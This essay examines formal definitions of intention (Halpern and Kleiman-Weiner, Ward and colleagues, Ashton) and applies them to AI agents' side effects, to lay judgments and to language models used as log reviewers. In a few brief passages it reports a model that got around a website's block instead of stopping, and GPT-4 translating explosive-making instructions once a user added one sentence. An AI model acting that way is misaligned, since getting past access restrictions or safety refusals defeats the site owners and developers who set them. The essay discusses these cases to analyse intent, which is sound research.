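Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention for an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Their basic idea is that an agent intends to affect something if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that thing. To test this, suppose that the outcome will happen whatever the agent does, and see whether some other action becomes at least as good:

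EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O as a would have made it)

Here a is the action the agent chose, a′ is an alternative, and O is the outcome in question. If the inequality holds, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer a once O is settled, so O was its reason for choosing a.

Suppose the new index is worth 10 to the agent, the delay is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. (All the utilities in this section are hypothetical.) Rebuilding the index is then worth 9. If the index were going to appear anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, more than rebuilding, so the agent intended to produce the index. If the export were going to be late anyway, doing nothing would be worth −1 and rebuilding would still be worth 9, so the agent did not intend the delay. The same conclusion about the delay follows if the agent is indifferent to it and values it at 0.

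The full definition is more complicated because an agent can have several reasons at once. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death alone would be enough to make him do it. If one death were guaranteed anyway, he would still plant the bomb to cause the other, so the test has to cover both together. The definition therefore allows O to be a set of outcomes, but only the smallest set that passes the test. Without that restriction, one could group the late export with the finished index and call both intended.

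A second step picks out which result the agent intended. If a doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer and the patient dies, the doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore count as intended only the best result the agent considered possible.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) argue that this second step is mistaken. They describe a recommender system whose goal is to keep a user watching. The best outcome is for the user to fall asleep with the app on, which the system cannot bring about. On the older definition, the system intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues instead apply the test to particular outcomes in particular circumstances, and prove that an agent can then intend only what its decision causes, according to its own model of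 the world.

They treat side effects the same way. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if something else had been certain to destroy the car anyway. The late export is also a known but unintended side effect, though people are much less likely to be upset by it.

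#### Testing it from the outside

Nobody can directly observe what an AI system values, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version of the test. An experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently.

They apply it to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went on to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change course.

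Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user also wrote that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

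To test whether the agent rebuilds the index in order to delay the export, one could tell it that maintenance will delay the export by ten minutes anyway. If it still rebuilds the index, the delay was not its reason.

The test can give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. Telling an agent about a delay could similarly make it more careful about delays.

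#### How the description changes the answer

The formal answer also depends on which variables are used to describe the situation. Suppose the rebuild is waiting in a queue, and the agent pauses the colleague's export so that the rebuild can start. If the pause and the export's lateness are separate variables, the agent intended the pause but not the lateness. If a single variable covers both, the agent intended both.

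Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same pattern in a trolley problem where a man's body stops the trolley before it reaches five others. Whoever diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him, unless the causal model represents being hit and dying as a single variable. They accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest using a single variable for someone who cannot imagine being hit and dying as separate events. That test is reasonable but hard to apply to a language model.

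The choice of alternatives matters too. Suppose the agent could rebuild the index at full speed, which would delay the export by thirty minutes, but it chooses a slower rebuild to keep the delay down to ten. The slow rebuild is worth 8.5 (10 for the index, −1 for the delay and −0.5 for the extra time) and the fast one is worth 7. If the export were going to be ten minutes late anyway, the fast rebuild would be worth 9, and the agent would switch to it. The agent therefore intended the ten-minute delay, according to the formula.

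This verdict makes sense if it means the agent intended to keep the delay to ten minutes. But a manager who reads "the agent intended to delay the export by ten minutes" will misjudge an agent that was being considerate. The definition no longer gives this verdict if the only alternative considered is doing nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of alternatives to whoever applies the definition, and recommend including those that are appropriate from various viewpoints.

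### Oblique intent

Criminal lawyers have long worried about defendants who say the harm they caused was not their aim. In the Law Commission's standard example, somebody puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, knowing the passengers will almost certainly die if it explodes. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent to this case and finds that, under that definition, the bomber intended the payout but not the deaths.

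Under the doctrine of oblique intent in England and Wales, a virtually certain side effect can count as intended even if nobody desired it. Juries in murder cases may infer intention if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. The American Model Penal Code has a similar category but calls it acting "knowingly".

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, adapts the idea to software. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it intends some other result and is almost certain that the side effect will follow, either from the action itself or from the action's success. In the formal version, the side effect's probability has to exceed a threshold C, by the agent's own estimate:

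P(side effect | action) > C, or P(side effect | action and intended result) > C

The definition no longer includes the agent's utilities, so it makes no difference whether the agent wanted the effect, minded it or did not care. The second condition covers unreliable plans. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the deaths are unlikely overall but nearly certain if the plan works, so the bomber obliquely intends them.

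The agent that rebuilds the index intends to produce the index and expects the delay. If the threshold C is 95%, the agent obliquely intends the delay when it is 98% sure of it, but not when it thinks a delay is only 60% likely even if the rebuild succeeds.

Ashton argues that oblique intent deserves particular attention in algorithms because they are more likely to cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a narrow goal than by aiming at harm. This is a good argument for applying the idea to harms, but oblique intent is far too broad as a general account of what an AI system intends. The system also obliquely intends to warm up the processor and add lines to a log file. Ashton notices something similar about the bomber, who could have gone shopping instead and so obliquely intends not to go shopping. Courts avoid this problem because they only ask about results that the law already prohibits.

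Ashton's definition of *direct* intent may be broader still. Under it, an agent directly intends a result if it had a choice, could foresee the result and either aimed at it or had an alternative that was less likely to cause it. Read literally, the clause about alternatives covers the late export, since doing nothing would have been less likely to delay it. Ashton argues that this clause reflects how courts infer an aim from what somebody did, as when a person fires a loaded gun at someone's head. But the clause would make nearly every avoidable side effect directly intended, so few results would be only obliquely intended.

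### When the export finishes early

Now suppose that the rebuild leaves useful data in the server's memory, so the agent predicts that the colleague's export will finish ten minutes *early*. Under Ashton's definition of oblique intent, nothing changes, because the probability is the same. If the agent does not care about the colleague's time, neither effect counts as intended under the other two definitions.

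If the agent cares a little about the saving, the saving can, oddly, count as intended even though the agent would have rebuilt the index without it. Suppose the saving is worth 1 to the agent, so that rebuilding is worth 11. Guaranteeing the index alone makes doing nothing worth 10, which is still less than rebuilding. Guaranteeing both makes doing nothing worth 11, the same as rebuilding, so the agent intended both. If the rebuild also uses computing time worth 2 to the agent, rebuilding is worth only 9. Guaranteeing the index is then enough, and the saving is no longer intended. A considerate agent can therefore count as intending to save its colleague time but not as intending to cause a delay.

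This is the reverse of the side-effect asymmetry, which also appears with neutral losses and gains. More people would probably say that the agent intentionally delayed the export than that it intentionally sped up the export. The causal theory predicts the same, because a delay might have deterred a more considerate agent, while saving time would not have.

| | Ten minutes late | Ten minutes early |
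|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Not intended | Not intended, unless the agent values it enough |
| Ward and colleagues | Not intended | Not intended, unless the agent values it enough |
| Ashton, oblique intent | Intended | Intended |
| Laypeople on "intentionally" (predicted) | More often yes | More often no |
| Laypeople on "its intention" (predicted) | Mostly no | Mostly no |

The predictions about laypeople are guesses based on stories about humans. In most of the neutral stories the agent bears the loss, but here a colleague does, and people seem less willing to call a loss to others intentional when the agent regrets it. They might therefore judge an AI agent that writes "unfortunately, this will hold up the export" differently from one that writes "the export can wait". Under the formal definitions, the wording would matter only if it revealed something about what the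 agent values or expects.

Ward and colleagues say that intent, as they define it, is distinct from intentional action, which should keep their definition from conflicting with how people use "intentionally". But they also call the destruction of Alice's car "unintentional", and they formally define what an agent "intentionally causes". Readers who know the chairman story may well disagree about the car. The definition fits ordinary usage much better if it covers only what an agent *intended*, since few people say that harming the environment was the chairman's intention.

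### What people say about robots

People may not judge a machine the way they judge a chairman. *You Did That on Purpose!* (2024), a study presented at the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, compared a human, a humanoid robot and an android (a robot made to look like a person). The side-effect asymmetry appeared for the human and the android, but not for the humanoid robot. In a mediation analysis, existing explanations could not account for the asymmetry in the android's case.

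The study suggests that the asymmetry becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like. It is hard to say how this applies to an agent that runs on a server, because it has no face but writes fluent sentences about what it is going to do, and nobody knows whether people respond more to appearance or to such sentences.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) studied the mental states that people attribute to machines. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or did not. The story ended with either a dry season in which many people fell seriously ill or a rainy one in which nobody did.

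When the story said Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, people agreed that he knew, whether he was a human, a company or a robot. They tended to disagree that he *wanted* to pollute it, though less strongly than when he did not know. The kind of agent made no significant difference to either answer. Stuart and Kneer also offered more cautious wordings, such as Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, but people did not prefer these for the robot.

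So laypeople will readily describe a machine as knowing about a side effect without wanting it. This combination separates the desire requirement from the foresight claim. The next question is whether they also say the robot polluted the groundwater intentionally. An earlier draft of Stuart and Kneer's paper lists that question among those asked, but its results section does not give the answers, and the published version omits the question.

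When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. When the robot knew about the pollution, they blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did (p = 0.047). Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human who can take responsibility. If so, judgments about an AI system's mind may depend partly on who else is available to blame.

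*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) adds a little more evidence. It mentions unpublished experiments by Ashton and Franklin that found only small differences in how people attribute intent to algorithms.

None of these studies tests a morally neutral side effect. Even in Stuart and Kneer's rainy-season case, the fertiliser pollutes the water a little, and Jarvis has risked other people's health. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people call an AI system's neutral side effect intentional. An experiment using the two versions of the export story would be easy to run, and it would be more informative if it also asked participants whether the agent wanted the effect.

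### When a language model is the judge

A developer with thousands of logs to review may ask a second language model whether the first one did something intentionally. The second model's judgments may show the same asymmetry.

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave language models 80 short stories about side effects, half of them good and half bad. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally the agent caused the effect. Raimondi and colleagues tested each model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a system for predicting text into an assistant. They collected 283 answers to every story, and these are the averages:

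| | Gap before fine-tuning | Bad effects, after | Good effects, after | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people gave bad effects an average rating of 7.62 and good effects 4.47, a gap of 3.15. The largest model's gap is nearly twice as wide. The three smaller models in the table rated both good and bad effects above the midpoint, unlike the people in that study. These comparisons are rough because the people had read only some of the stories.

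Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the bias. They may be right, but a model without fine-tuning is also bad at answering questions. It may give every story a middling rating because it is hardly responding to the question, and then it would show no gap even if it had learned the bias from human writing. Testing it on a few stories about obvious accidents and obviously deliberate acts would have settled this.

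They could also remove the gap in fine-tuned models by replacing the internal activity at a single layer with that of the same model before fine-tuning. Across the three models they tested, the gap fell to zero in two and to 0.03 in the third. This is not very surprising, because by their own measurements, activity in the models before fine-tuning hardly differs between good and bad stories, so the later layers have little to tell them apart by.

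The models are small by current standards, and no story had a neutral side effect, so the results do not establish that a reviewing model would treat a late export differently from an early one. But they are a good reason to check. A developer can replace "late" with "early" in a sample of logs, changing nothing else, and see whether the reviewer's answers about intention differ. If they do, the reviewer is responding to whether the effect was welcome.

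### Unintended by whom

Suppose a developer reports that its model took "unintended actions" on a real website. The developer had asked the model to collect some figures, and when the site blocked the model, it found a way around the block instead of stopping.

Developers can fairly call these actions "unintended", but the model may still have intended them. A model normally works around a restriction in order to finish a task. If the restriction had been certain to disappear anyway, the model would have had no reason to work around it, so by Ward and colleagues' definition it probably intended to get past the restriction. Other consequences for the website might have been side effects that the model predicted or never considered. "Unintended actions" could refer to any of these, and a reader who takes it to mean that the model acted by accident would be badly misled.

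The late export is different because neither the developer nor the agent was aiming at it. If the developer knew that the agent's jobs would hold up other people's work and released the agent anyway, the developer would be the one with a known side effect.

In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case that Ashton describes, the court had to decide whose state of mind counted when a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the going rate after a fault at the exchange. The programs involved were deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. The court therefore looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. Ashton cites a suggestion that systems which learn their own behaviour may need different treatment, with the programmer as employer and the AI system as agent.

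### One word or three

A developer could answer three separate questions instead of deciding whether the agent intended the delay. Did the agent *predict* the effect, and how likely did it think the effect was? Did it *pursue* the effect, as a goal or as a means? If it predicted the effect without pursuing it, did it *accept* the effect by going ahead when it could have done something else? The agent predicted and accepted the delay but did not pursue it.

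The main advantage of separate answers is that each depends on different evidence. The note in the agent's reasoning is good evidence that it predicted the delay, although a missing note would not prove that it had failed to. Testing whether it pursued the delay requires guaranteeing the delay and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Saying that it accepted the delay requires knowing what else it could have done. A single "yes" or "no" doesn't show which of these somebody has checked. Readers may fill in the rest themselves, and they are likely to do so differently for a delay than for a saving.

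Many laws depend on the word "intended", which is a serious reason to keep it. Ashton's example is spoofing, the offence of placing orders on a financial market with the intent to cancel them before anyone can accept. Placing and cancelling orders is otherwise legal, so the rule cannot apply to a trading algorithm if nobody will say what it intended. Ashton and Franklin make the same point about competition law, which often prohibits conduct intended to drive other companies out of business.

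But laws use "intent" in different ways. Spoofing seems to require that the trader aimed to cancel the order, whereas for murder it can be enough that the killer foresaw a death as virtually certain. A record that distinguishes pursuing an outcome from predicting it can be used under either rule, but the word "intended" alone may reflect the wrong one.

"Predicted and accepted" also sounds rather mild, since it describes both the ten-minute delay and the deaths of the passengers on the bombed plane. Sidgwick wanted to rule out this kind of excuse, and a developer with something to hide might prefer the gentler phrase. The remedy is to state how bad the effect was and how likely the agent thought it was, because the word "intended" would not convey these things either.

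The three answers are not always available. Some systems learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation, without a model of what will happen next, so there may be no prediction to find. Ashton and Franklin argue that such systems can still act with intent, because intent requires wanting a result and acting on a belief that the action might bring it about, but doesn't require planning. One could still test what such a system pursues by changing its surroundings. But there might be no clear answer to whether it predicted a side effect, and the entry would then be "unknown".

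On balance, separate answers are better for incident reports and safety research, because people need to know what to fix. An agent that did not predict the delay needs better forecasts. One that predicted and accepted it may need to value its colleagues' time differently, and one that pursued it has a goal that nobody gave it. Where a law or policy requires a verdict on intent, the report can include one, as long as it specifies the definition used and whose intent is being judged.
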